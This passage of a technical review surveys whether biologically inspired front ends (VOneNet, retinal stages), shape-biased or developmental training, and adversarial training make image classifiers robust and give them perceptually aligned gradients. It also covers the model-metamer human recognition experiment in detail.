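| L1 40 | 64.2% | 40.5% |
| L1 160 | 40.4% | 3.9% |
| L2 0.15 | 65.3% | 43.7% |
| L2 0.6 | 44.3% | 4.2% |
| L∞ 1/1020 | 61.9% | 29.7% |
| L∞ 1/255 | 30.3% | 1.1% |

Without noise, a network with V1's filters and cell types is almost as fragile as a standard ResNet-50. At 1/255, they differ by 0.3 points.

The filters still matter in combination with the noise. When Dapello and colleagues added the same noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50, its combined robustness to attacks and corruptions improved less than half as much as VOneResNet50's. They don't explain this interaction. A trainable first block might learn to produce larger responses, which would reduce the noise relative to the signal. The VOneBlock's filters are fixed, so training can't reduce the relative noise that way.

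The network can average the noise away because each channel's noise is independent. This might be why networks with only 64 or 128 V1 channels were more robust to attack than those with more. The noise may also explain the poor results in fog, where low contrast produces weak responses that the noise can easily drown out. Removing the noise raised accuracy in fog by 12 points.

Most of the benefit comes from training with noise rather than from randomness during the attack. When Dapello and colleagues switched off the noise in the trained VOneResNet50 for both the attack and the test, the network kept more than half of its gain over the standard network. The layers after the VOneBlock must therefore have learned features that are harder to disrupt.

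This result weakens the idea that similarity to V1 itself makes a network robust. VOneResNet50 explains nearly the same share of the variance in the neurons' responses with and without noise, but its robustness differs greatly between the two. Dapello and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear when and why matching biology helps.

### Does the front end have to match biology?

Drawing the filter settings uniformly made little difference in 2020, but Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) came to a different conclusion in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*. They built two versions of a VOneNet from ResNet-18, one with filter settings drawn from the biological distributions and the other with settings drawn uniformly and independently from the same ranges. They removed the noise from both and trained four copies of each on Tiny ImageNet.

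Averaged over the 15 corruptions, accuracy was 22.1% for the standard ResNet-18, 23.9% for the biological version and 21.8% for the uniform one. The biological version beat the uniform one on every corruption. Uniform sampling lowered accuracy by 8.72% relative to the biological version, or about two percentage points.

A possible cause is that the uniform version contains filters that V1 lacks. In monkeys, a neuron's preferred frequency is related to the size of its receptive field, so some combinations of the two are rare. Barbulescu and colleagues estimated how strongly each group of filters influenced the next layer. In the uniform version, much of the influence came from filters with fine stripes and many cycles, which the biological version lacks.

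This result doesn't show that matching V1's distributions is necessary, because some other non-biological distribution might work just as well. The study also didn't include adversarial attacks. In the 2020 experiment, uniform sampling left accuracy under attack unchanged within the margin of error, so there is no evidence that adversarial robustness depends on matching V1's distributions.

Signals reach V1 from the retina through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) added a fixed model of these stages. The model first replaces each pixel x with (x − m)/m, where m is the average brightness of its surroundings. It then applies filters with a centre and an opposing surround, three for colour contrasts and one for brightness. It also divides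 the brightness filter's responses by the local contrast.

They tested this retinal stage alone, the VOneBlock alone and the two together, again on Tiny ImageNet and without noise. The table shows the relative change in average accuracy on corrupted images compared with the unmodified network.

| Front end | ResNet-18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock | +10.3% | +2.8% |
| Retinal stage | +12.7% | +13.7% |
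| Retinal stage and VOneBlock (EVNet) | +18.1% | +20.7% |

For ResNet-18, the 18.1% relative gain is a rise from about 22% to 26% accuracy. Clean accuracy fell by about 4% in relative terms. Piper and colleagues suggest that the gains from the retinal stage and the VOneBlock add up because the first makes the network less sensitive to brightness and contrast, while the second makes it less sensitive to position. They did not test adversarial attacks either.

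In *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) developed EVNets further with a "SubcorticalBlock", fitted to match the responses of subcortical neurons as closely as possible. The Champalimaud Foundation (2025), the Lisbon institute where Marques works, calls the gain in overall robustness substantial.

Another front end imitates gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between cells in the retina. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) reports that placing a fixed filter based on these connections before various networks makes them much more robust to several attacks. During training, no error signal passes from the network back into the filter. Dapello and colleagues' attacks differentiated through the VOneBlock. If the attacks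 in this paper did not differentiate through the filter, they would have underestimated what an attacker can do.

### What a fixed front end does to input gradients

These studies measure accuracy, but the design of the VOneBlock also makes it possible to work out part of what a VOneNet's gradients look like. Let S be the score of a class, and let a_j be the activation of unit j, which is one channel at one position. By the chain rule,

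$$\nabla_x S=\sum_j \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j}\,\nabla_x a_j .$$

For a simple cell, the gradient of a_j is the unit's own Gabor filter G_j if the unit is active, and zero otherwise. For a complex cell, it is

$$\nabla_x a_j=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{s_j\,G_j+\tilde s_j\,\tilde G_j}{\sqrt{s_j^2+\tilde s_j^2}} .$$

This is also a Gabor patch, with the same orientation and frequency as the unit's two filters. Its phase matches the stripes already in the image, so following it makes them stronger or weaker. The noise only multiplies each patch by 1 + ξ/(2√a_j). For a unit at its resting activity of 0.073 spikes, that factor is 1 + 1.85ξ, which is negative in about 29% of draws. A single draw therefore gives an unreliable gradient, and averaging over several draws helps.

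A VOneNet's input gradient is always a weighted sum of Gabor patches, whatever the rest of the network has learned. A sum of patches can't contain frequencies that are missing from all of them. The finest pattern pixels can show repeats every two pixels, or 14 times per degree, while the filters' stripes repeat at most 5.6 times per degree. A filter at that upper limit with n_x = 0.5 responds about 66,000 times more weakly to the finest pattern than to its preferred one. The limit isn't sharp, because filters that span only a small fraction of a cycle respond to a broad range of frequencies, but a VOneNet's gradient should still contain much less pixel-level noise than a standard network's.

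That leaves a great deal of freedom. If 5.6 cycles per degree were a sharp cut-off, roughly 19,000 of the 150,528 independent image patterns would remain, or about an eighth. The VOneBlock has 1.6 million units to combine them, and the trained layers set the weight of each unit, ∂S/∂a_j. Depending on these weights, the patches could add up to a goldfinch or to coarse, stripy static.

The front end works like an image prior built into the network. It suppresses many, but far from all, changes that lead away from natural images, and it contains no information about classes. Tightening the frequency limit doesn't make a network more robust. Removing the filters above 2 cycles per degree, which leaves only filters with stripes of at least 14 pixels per cycle, lowered accuracy under attack by 3.8 points.

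The noise is more likely to make the gradients meaningful, because it affects the weights. The argument is the same as for noise added to pixels. With a single output f and a squared-error loss, small noise of variance a_j in each unit adds approximately

$$\sum_j a_j\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}\right)^2$$

to the training loss. This penalises the weights in the sum of patches, especially those of the most active units. The network can reduce the penalty most cheaply by lowering weights that contribute little to classification. The noise in a VOneNet isn't small, so the formula is only a guide, but it fits the finding that training with noise is responsible for most of the robustness.

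Dapello and colleagues have already trained the networks needed to test this. VOneResNet50 has the same filters with and without noise, so its gradients have the same frequency limits. If a large-epsilon targeted attack produced recognisable objects only on the version trained with noise, the filters could not be the explanation. If it produced them on both versions, the noise-free one would be a serious candidate for a model that has perceptual alignment but almost no robustness.

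There seems to be no published attack of this kind on a VOneNet. In the closest example, Dapello and colleagues altered a photograph of an Egyptian cat just enough to fool each network under each of the three norms. The standard ResNet-50 classified all three of its versions as a sleeping bag, while VOneResNet50 classified its three versions as a barrel, a Norwegian elkhound and a schipperke. The last two are dog breeds, which are more plausible mistakes for a cat. However, the changes are far too small to depict a dog, and one photograph is little evidence of a pattern.

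Indirect evidence gives little reason to think that the VOneBlock changes which features the later layers use. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* replaced the first layer of a blur-trained AlexNet with the VOneBlock. The researchers expected this to make the network better at recognising filtered images and more sensitive to the overall arrangement of shapes, but its results hardly changed. In a later experiment, people recognised the metamers of a VOneNet built from AlexNet less well than those of an AlexNet with a simple low-pass filter.

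Training a whole network to resemble V1 may do more than adding a fixed V1 model as the first layer. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) reports that one group trained a network jointly on ImageNet and on recordings from macaque V1, and found that it relied more on the salient parts of an image and less on irrelevant perturbations. The recordings directly influenced that network's trained weights, whereas VOneNet's trained weights come from ordinary training on ImageNet.

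## Training for shape instead of texture

VOneNet replaces a network's first layer. Another approach is to change the training images so that the network learns to recognise objects by their shape, as people mostly do. Adversarially trained networks rely more on shape than standard ones, so shape training might also produce perceptually aligned gradients. Researchers have measured the decisions of shape-trained networks in detail but have paid little attention to their gradients.

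### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested networks on pictures whose shape and texture indicate different classes, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They collected 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures from 16 everyday categories, keeping only those that four standard networks all classified correctly. They then used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the textures of another, to make 1,280 combinations. Of these, 80 don't count because their shape and texture come from the same category.

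A decision can match the shape, the texture or neither. Shape bias is the share of shape decisions among those that match one of the two cues:

$$B_{\text{shape}}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Suppose a network classifies 100 cue-conflict pictures, and 45 of its decisions match the shape and 15 match the texture. The other 40 match neither and don't count, so its shape bias is 45/60, or 75%. A network with only three shape decisions and one texture decision would also score 75%. The score measures how often the network follows shape when its decision matches one of the cues, so a high score doesn't mean that it recognises shapes well.

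People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The standard networks ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. Geirhos and colleagues told another group of participants to ignore the shapes and name the textures, but this group still showed a substantial shape bias.

### Stylized ImageNet

To train a network that can't rely on texture, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. They used AdaIN, which passes the photograph through a network, shifts and rescales each feature map so that its mean and standard deviation match the painting's, and turns the result back into a picture. The outlines mostly survive, but the textures no longer indicate the class. The cue-conflict pictures were made with a different style-transfer method, so a network couldn't do well on them just by learning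 the quirks of AdaIN.

They checked that the textures had become uninformative by testing networks that process only small patches of an image. A network limited to 9-by-9-pixel patches had the correct class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10.0% of stylized pictures, even after training on stylized pictures.

Training on Stylized ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The effect on robustness to corruptions depended on whether training also included ordinary photographs. The corruption error in the table is relative to AlexNet's, and lower is better.

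| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ImageNet | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 76.7 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 60.18% | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.59% | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.72% | 73.8 |

The network with the 81% shape bias, trained only on stylized pictures, was slightly less robust overall than the standard one, although the paper's full title says that increasing shape bias improves robustness. It handled noise better and most kinds of blur worse. The overall improvement came from training on both stylized and ordinary pictures. On a separate set of distortions, the stylized network beat the standard one almost everywhere, with blur again the exception.

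All these results concern decisions. Geirhos and colleagues did not run adversarial attacks, examine input gradients or invert the network. A later metamer experiment, though, included a network trained on Stylized ImageNet.

### Shape bias in adversarially trained networks

There is a plausible argument that shape bias should align gradients. If a network decides by shape, raising its "goldfinch" score should require the outline of a goldfinch, so following the gradient should draw that outline. The networks already known to have aligned gradients also seem to fit this argument.

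Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks in nine ways and tested them on altered pictures. They also included an "underfit" standard network, whose clean accuracy was about as low as that of some adversarially trained networks. The table shows some of their Tiny ImageNet results. The last column covers only pictures the network had classified correctly before stylization.

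| Training | Accuracy under attack, L∞ 8/255 | Accuracy after stylization |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.01% | 7.25% |
| Standard, underfit | 0.01% | 7.16% |
| Adversarial, 1/255 | 0.18% | 18.31% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 14.25% | 18.81% |

The smallest training budget reduced reliance on texture almost as much as the largest, which fits Aggarwal and colleagues' finding that small budgets are enough to align gradients. The effect was smaller on Caltech-256, another set of photographs. Accuracy after stylization rose there from 16.83% to between 19.75% and 22.53%.

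Other tests supported the same conclusion. When Zhang and Zhu cut pictures into tiles and shuffled them, which destroys shape but keeps texture, adversarially trained networks usually lost more accuracy than standard ones. With fine detail filtered out of the Caltech-256 pictures, an adversarially trained network kept 71.1% accuracy and the standard one 15.8%. With only fine detail left, the adversarially trained network had 3.6% accuracy and the standard one 16.5%.

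They examined gradients, both raw and averaged with SmoothGrad. The adversarially trained networks' gradient maps followed the contours of objects, even in stylized pictures, while those of the standard and underfit networks were noisy. They compared the maps by eye and looked only at gradients at given pictures, not at image synthesis.

One of their side experiments is more informative about the cause. They trained a network against an attacker who warps the picture slightly instead of changing its pixel values independently. The network was about as robust to PGD as a standard network, and its gradient maps were still far from those of the PGD-trained network. A slightly warped photograph still looks natural, so this training does little to make the network ignore unnatural changes. The off-manifold account of Srinivas and colleagues would therefore predict this result. The result also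 means that whether adversarial training aligns gradients depends on the attack.

Zhang and Zhu asked whether less reliance on texture could bring robustness without adversarial training. Their experiments can't settle this, because adversarial training may cause both the robustness and the reduced reliance on texture. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) also found that robust networks decide by shape, but that their hidden units respond to simple, low-level features and are neither strongly shape-biased nor strongly texture-biased. A network can therefore have a strong shape bias in its decisions without having units that specialise in shape.

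### Separating shape bias from the training that produced it

Stylization removes texture information, but it also makes the training pictures much more varied. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated these effects by training networks on edge maps, which are black-and-white outlines without texture. They used a ResNet-18 and 20 ImageNet classes, and the training of every network also included ordinary photographs. The decision counts below come from 100 cue-conflict pictures, and the shape bias is calculated from them with the usual formula.

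| Special training pictures | Shape decisions | Texture decisions | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.69% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.64% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.01% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.81% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.55% |
| Photographs blended with stylized edge maps | 22 | 13 | 63% | 78.96% |

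Mummadi and colleagues say that training on edge maps produces a stronger shape bias than training on stylized photographs. The edge-trained network did make more shape decisions, and shuffling image tiles hurt it more. But by the usual formula its shape bias was weaker, because it also made more texture decisions. Mummadi and colleagues' main conclusion holds under either measure. Edge maps greatly increased shape bias without improving accuracy on corrupted pictures, and the network most accurate on those pictures had only a moderate shape bias. They attribute the robustness to the variety of styles and regard the shape bias as a by-product.

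They also retrained a standard network on stylized pictures, changing only the scale and shift values in its normalization layers. Shape decisions rose from 63 to 130 out of 400, although the convolutional filters stayed the same. The network must already have had features related to shape but given them little weight. Reweighting existing features can therefore raise shape bias, and the gradient still passes through the same filters.

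Common augmentations affect shape bias too. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that colour distortion, noise and blur lower texture bias, while random crops raise it. Training with noise also seems to align gradients, so shape bias and alignment could occur together simply because the same training produces both.

Mummadi and colleagues studied corruptions but not adversarial attacks. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) studied both in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, which compares 48 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in their training. Their PGD attack had an L∞ budget of 0.5/255, small enough for some standard networks to keep part of their accuracy. Among the networks without adversarial training, they found no significant correlation between shape bias and accuracy under attack. The most robust networks were all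 adversarially trained, and the best of them had a shape bias of only about 0.5.

At higher shape biases, the adversarially trained networks did worse. This may partly reflect the test's small attack budget, since the strongest adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, which limits accuracy under attack. For example, the network trained with an L2 budget of 5 classified 56.14% of images correctly when clean and 53.63% under attack. Still, adversarially trained ResNet-50s are the standard example of aligned gradients. If they typically have a shape bias of about 0.5, alignment doesn't require a shape bias close to that of humans.

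Gavrikov and Keuper also measured how much of its accuracy each network keeps when images retain only their coarse structure. The network trained on Stylized ImageNet kept 56%, less than the standard network's 63%, despite its shape bias of 0.81. Across all 48 networks, reliance on coarse structure correlated with adversarial robustness, so the lower figure is a bad sign for the network trained on Stylized ImageNet. The study examined only the networks' decisions, not their gradients or inversions.

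Training can increase a network's shape bias without improving its perceptual alignment. Suppose pictures can change in three independent directions: shape, texture and pixel-level static. The gradient of a texture-biased network's score might be (1, 3, 4), and shape training might change it to (3, 0.5, 4). The network now follows shape instead of texture in a cue-conflict picture. But static still accounts for 63% of the squared gradient (16/25.25), compared with 62% before (16/26). If the answer changes when the score falls by 1, the shortest attack has a length of 0.20 in both cases.

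The numbers are invented, but the cue-conflict test does leave out the third direction. The paintings used to make Stylized ImageNet have many textures, so a network trained on it learns to ignore texture. But they contain little of the static that dominates standard networks' gradients, so the training does less to teach the network to ignore static.

### Very large models

Shape bias also appears in very large models that weren't trained for it. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes ViT-22B, a Google image model more than five times the size of the largest earlier model of its type. The paper reports that ViT-22B was more robust and that its balance of shape and texture matched human perception better than any previous model's. Such robustness often means accuracy on unusual or degraded pictures, which isn't evidence that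 a model resists worst-case perturbations. No one seems to have published a study of ViT-22B's input gradients or of images made by inverting it.

More training data and larger models don't reliably increase shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper tested a ResNet-50 trained on 100 million additional images and found a shape bias of 0.21, the same as the standard network's. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found no clear relationship between shape bias and language model size in systems that answer questions about pictures. One version of InstructBLIP scored 68.2%, while OpenAI's GPT-4V had one of the lowest shape biases in the study. These scores are based on the models' answers, so they don't show whether the models' gradients are perceptually aligned.

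### Training modelled on infant vision

Newborns' vision is blurred, low in contrast and nearly colourless, and it improves over years. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) compiled measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and altered the networks' training images to imitate this development. In the balanced version of their method, each pass through the training data corresponds to two months of life. All tests use sharp, full-colour images.

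The method makes three changes to each picture. For visual acuity, it applies a Gaussian blur with standard deviation

$$\sigma=\frac{4\cdot(20/600)\cdot w}{100\,x},$$

where w is the picture's width in pixels and x is acuity as a fraction of normal adult vision. On a picture 224 pixels wide, an acuity of 20/600 gives a blur of about 9 pixels, and normal adult acuity gives 0.3.

For contrast sensitivity, the method splits the picture into spatial frequencies and deletes those with power below the threshold

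$$T_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}.$$

P_max is the power of the strongest frequency, t is the age in months, and C_t is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The settings β and λ control the threshold at birth and how fast it falls. With β = 0.0001 and C_t = 0, the method deletes every frequency whose power is less than one ten-thousandth of P_max.

For colour, it blends a grey copy of the picture with the original, with the original's share growing as colour vision matures.

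Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories. The standard network had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 62.99%. A mild version of the training schedule raised these to 0.70 and 65.03%. The balanced version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The strongest version reached a shape bias of 0.90, the same as four-year-old children. Shuffling the stages of the schedule resulted in a lower shape bias.

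Blur contributed surprisingly little to shape bias. The full schedule gave a shape bias of 0.85. The contrast schedule alone gave 0.73, and the acuity schedule, which controls blur, gave 0.41 on its own. Earlier studies had concentrated on blur, and according to Lu and colleagues, training with fixed stages of blur improved robustness but left shape bias far below the human level. The two schedules overlap, however. Fine detail in photographs usually has little power, so the contrast threshold also removes much of it, though how much depends on the picture.

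The weak effect of blur also fits the earlier two-pixel example, in which a weight that never affects the output during training keeps its random starting value. Training on noisy pictures can teach a network to ignore fine detail, but training on blurred pictures can't, because they contain none. Lu and colleagues indeed found that the acuity schedule did little to improve accuracy on noisy pictures.

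Their adversarial results show a real but small gain. With gradient-based attacks at the largest budgets they tried, the balanced version did much better than the standard network:

| Attack | Standard | Developmental training |
|---|---|---|
| One step, L∞ 0.001 | 17% | 40% |
| PGD, L∞ 0.001 | 11% | 39% |

A budget of 0.001 is only about 3% of the customary 8/255, and close to the weaker L∞ budget in the VOneNet tests. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for the gain, because the network is an ordinary ResNet-50 with no randomness or special processing at test time. Accuracy at 1/255 would still be more informative.

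Lu and colleagues also report that developmental training did better than adversarial training on "black-box attacks". These attacks add Gaussian, uniform or impulse noise without searching for a damaging pattern, so they don't measure adversarial robustness as defined here. The adversarially trained networks did well on the gradient-based attacks. But developmental training took less than a quarter of the computing time and gave a higher shape bias.

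It also improved shape recognition on a harder test, in which objects appear only as arrangements of elements in a scene, such as buildings that form the outline of a cat. The strongest version recognised 36.21% of these shapes, compared with 8.71% for a standard ResNet-50 and 14.32% for one trained on stylized pictures. A model trained on stylized pictures can therefore score high on the cue-conflict test without being much good at recognising a shape from its overall arrangement.

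*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) applied similar colour and acuity schedules, along with smoothly changing scenes, to networks that learn from videos without labels. It reports better robustness to corruptions, which is again only weak evidence about the networks' gradients.

Lu and colleagues examined their networks with Grad-CAM, which combines gradients and activations at the last convolutional layer into a coarse heat map, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a decision back to the pixels by its own rules. They did not examine raw input gradients or inversions. The heat maps concentrated on the object more in the developmentally trained network than in either the standard or the adversarially trained one, even though adversarial training is the best-established way to align input gradients. A heat map shows where the evidence for a class lies, but a network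 can find that evidence in the right place and still have noisy pixel gradients. Geirhos and colleagues and Lu and colleagues have both published their code, so other researchers could run a large-epsilon targeted attack on these networks to see whether their gradients produce shapes.

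## The metamer experiment: human recognition of images matched to a model

Most of the pictures discussed so far came from different optimisers and priors, and researchers judged them by eye. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied a single test to many of the same kinds of model. They generated images by following each network's gradients from faint noise, without an image prior, and asked people what the images showed. The networks included two CLIP models, two networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, a VOneNet and several adversarially trained networks, but no smoothed classifier. The study also covers models of hearing, with broadly similar results.

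### Too much invariance or too much sensitivity

In colour science, metamers are lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look the same to people. A model metamer is an image that produces the same activations in a layer of a network as a natural image does. Any network that recognises objects has to discard some differences between images, such as changes in a cat's pose. If it discards only differences that don't matter to human recognition, people should recognise its metamers as the same kind of object as the original. If they can't, the network is invariant to differences that matter to people.

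Adversarial examples expose the opposite fault, too much sensitivity to changes that people can't see. A robust network must give the original's class to every image that people can't distinguish from the original. The metamer test instead concerns images that the network doesn't distinguish from the original, and a network passes only if people recognize all of them as the original's class.

A model can be adversarially robust without having metamers that people recognize, and vice versa. A network that gives the same output for every image is perfectly robust, but its metamers for any photograph include unrecognizable static. A layer that copies every pixel has only the original image as a metamer, even if the later layers are fragile. Feather and colleagues similarly note that a model that reproduces its input would pass their test, so we can conclude little from a pass alone.

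Participants named the object instead of judging whether the metamer and the original looked identical. A test of identical appearance would be too strict for a network trained only to classify, because people can use any visible difference to tell two images apart, including differences irrelevant to recognising the object.

### How to make a metamer

Let A be the activations that a photograph produces at some stage of a network, and A′ those of the image under construction. The search changes the pixels to minimise

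$$\frac{\|A-A'\|}{\|A\|}$$

while the network's weights stay fixed. It starts from grey with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of the 255 brightness steps. It then takes 24,000 gradient steps. Each step can have an L2 length of at most 1 at the beginning, and this limit halves every 3,000 steps. The main experiments use no smoothness penalty, augmentations or limit on the total change.

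The ReLU function has a derivative of zero for negative inputs, so many units would contribute no gradient at the start of the search. When matching activations immediately after a ReLU, Feather and colleagues therefore treated that ReLU's derivative as 1 everywhere. They used the true derivatives for all other layers.

Information in these networks only flows forward, so an image that matches the original at one stage also matches it at every later stage, including the predicted class. Earlier stages can still differ, so an image matched at a later stage can depart further from the original.

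Feather and colleagues showed people only images that met two criteria. First, the image's activations had to match the original's far better than those of random pairs of training images match each other. They measured this match in three ways and compared each measure with its values for a million random pairs. Second, the network had to assign the image to the same category as the original. A failure of the optimisation therefore can't easily explain an unrecognisable metamer. Among the metamers shown, small differences in match quality did not predict how well people recognised them.

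The earlier two-pixel example shows how the search works. Natural images lie along the horizontal axis, the original is (1, 0), and the search starts at (0, 0.2), where 0.2 is faint noise. A network with gradient (3, 4) has an output of 3 for the original. The search follows this gradient and reaches the same output at about (0.26, 0.55), where the image has only about a quarter of the original's natural content and nearly three times the starting noise. For a network with gradient (3, 0), the search reaches the original's output at (1, 0.2), which has all of the natural content and no added noise.

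For the network with gradient (3, 0), the image (1, 100) is also a metamer, but the search doesn't find it because the search starts close to grey. The result therefore depends on the direction of a network's gradients as well as on what information its layers discard. This dependence on gradients makes the experiment relevant to perceptual alignment, but a recognisable metamer doesn't prove that all metamers of the same layer are recognisable. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not sample metamers evenly. They say this can't explain why people failed to recognise so many metamers, but it could affect the size of the differences between models.

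### The recognition task

The photographs came from the ImageNet validation set, 25 for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bicycle, clock and truck. In each trial, participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds and then a noise pattern for another 300, before clicking one of 16 icons. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people classified 88.8% of unaltered photographs correctly, and the online participants did at least as well.

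Feather and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and ran 12 experiments on images. Of 417 people who tried a short demonstration, 341 passed it and continued. The analysis includes the 270 who also got at least 15 of 16 very easy check trials right. From a pilot study, the researchers estimated that 18 participants would be enough to detect the smallest difference of interest, so they aimed for 20 per experiment.

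Participants saw each of the 400 photographs only once, either unaltered or as a metamer from one stage of one network, so nobody could recognise a metamer by remembering its original.

The table lists the main comparisons between networks. An interaction means the difference between networks depends on the stage. Partial η² is the share of variation that an effect accounts for after removing other effects. A high value means the effect was consistent, though it may still be small in percentage points.

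| Comparison | Participants | People's recognition of the metamers | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised and supervised ResNet-50 | 21 | Better for some self-supervised networks at intermediate stages | Interaction: F = 16.0, P < 0.0001, partial η² = 0.44 |
| Self-supervised and supervised AlexNet | 23 | Slightly different across stages | Interaction: F = 3.13, P = 0.0018, partial η² = 0.12 |
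| Stylized ImageNet and ordinary training, ResNet-50 | 21 | No detectable difference | Interaction: F = 0.225, P = 0.979 |
| Stylized ImageNet and ordinary training, AlexNet | 21 | No detectable difference | Interaction: F = 0.949, P = 0.487 |
| Adversarial and ordinary training | 20 per architecture | Much better with adversarial training | F > 104, P < 0.0001, partial η² > 0.85 |
| Adversarial and equal-sized random perturbations | 20 per architecture | Much better with adversarial perturbations | F > 121, P < 0.0001, partial η² > 0.86 |
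| Standard AlexNet with and without smoothness penalties | 20 | Better with the penalties | F > 131, P < 0.0001, partial η² > 0.87 |
| Adversarial training and smoothness penalties, AlexNet | 20 | Better with adversarial training | F > 80, P < 0.0001, partial η² > 0.81 |

### Networks without adversarial training

The five standard networks were AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and CORnet-S. Metamers from the networks' early stages look much like the original photographs, and people recognised them. Recognition fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified these images as well as they classified the originals. People's errors on the late-stage metamers showed no reliable pattern, so there was no sign that the images consistently resembled some other object.

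Feather and colleagues also tested five networks pretrained on larger datasets: CLIP with a ResNet-50 image network, CLIP with a ViT-B/32, a large Vision Transformer, and two networks (a ResNet-50 and a ResNeXt-101) trained partly on a huge collection of loosely labelled images. Human recognition of their metamers fell in the same way, despite the additional training data. For each of the ten networks, human and model recognition differed significantly, and the difference grew significantly across stages (P < 0.0001).

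The metamer experiment is the best evidence so far on ordinary CLIP's gradients. Earlier tests without a strong image prior produced noise from CLIP, but researchers judged those images by eye or with other networks. In this experiment, people failed to recognise images matched to the late stages of two CLIP models. The targets were complete sets of activations from photographs, which contain more visual detail than a text embedding, so vague targets can't explain the failure.

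Networks that learn without labels did little better. SimCLR, MoCo v2 and BYOL learn to give similar representations to differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same picture, and IPCL applies a related method to AlexNet. Some had more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages, but recognition approached chance at the final stage. These networks learn to ignore certain changes that people also ignore, such as cropping, but they evidently still ignore many other things that people rely on.

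Training on Stylized ImageNet, where painted textures replace the original ones, made no detectable difference to how well people recognized metamers from ResNet-50 or AlexNet. The result covers one kind of shape training and agrees with the earlier argument that such training teaches a network to ignore texture but does little about static.

### Adversarial training, random perturbations and smoothness

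Adversarial training made the clearest difference. Feather and colleagues tested five adversarially trained networks, three ResNet-50s and two AlexNets, with different perturbation budgets. People recognised the metamers of all five significantly better than those of the corresponding standard networks. This controlled experiment confirms what the MIT group concluded from pictures in 2019.

Despite the improvement, people still found late-stage metamers from every network much harder to recognise than photographs. The task also makes the networks look better than they are, because people choosing from 16 options can score above chance on badly distorted images. Scores would probably be lower if people had to name the images themselves.

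Feather and colleagues also trained networks on random perturbations of the same size, to test whether the perturbations had to be adversarial. These networks did not show the same benefit. People recognised final-stage metamers from an AlexNet trained on random perturbations no better than chance. They recognised final-stage metamers from the adversarially trained AlexNet about as well as metamers from an intermediate stage of the randomly perturbed one.

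Another experiment used a standard AlexNet with an image prior, so the search also minimised a total variation penalty and a penalty on extreme pixel values. Because these penalties kept the images too close to grey at the usual step size, Feather and colleagues also tried steps 16 times as large. Recognition improved at both step sizes, but less than it did with adversarial training.

This comparison is close to the control missing from the CLIP inversions, because people judged images from both a standard network with a prior and an adversarially trained network without one. It shows that a prior can make a standard network's images more recognisable without changing the network. It doesn't show how well a stronger prior, such as the multi-resolution components of Direct Ascent Synthesis, would work. The experiment also didn't test the adversarially trained network with the penalties, so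 we don't know how large any remaining gap would be under the same prior.

Metamers made with the penalties tended to match the original's activations less closely, and strong smoothing sometimes prevented an adequate match. With the strongest total variation penalty, only 2 of 400 metamers from AlexNet's first stage met the criteria. Feather and colleagues therefore used weaker penalties for early stages. They also argue that any prior defeats the purpose of the test, which is to find out what the model itself has in common with human vision.

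### Why random perturbations may fail where smoothing succeeds

The failure of random perturbations seems to contradict Kaur and colleagues, who obtained recognisable pictures from a network trained on random noise. One possible explanation is the size of the noise. The ResNet-50 with an L2 budget of 3 has a counterpart trained on random changes of the same length. In an image with 150,528 values, a random change of length 3 has a typical component along any given direction of only

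$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\approx 0.008.$$

To first order, an adversarial change of the same length is nearly 400 times as effective, because all of it lies in the most damaging direction.

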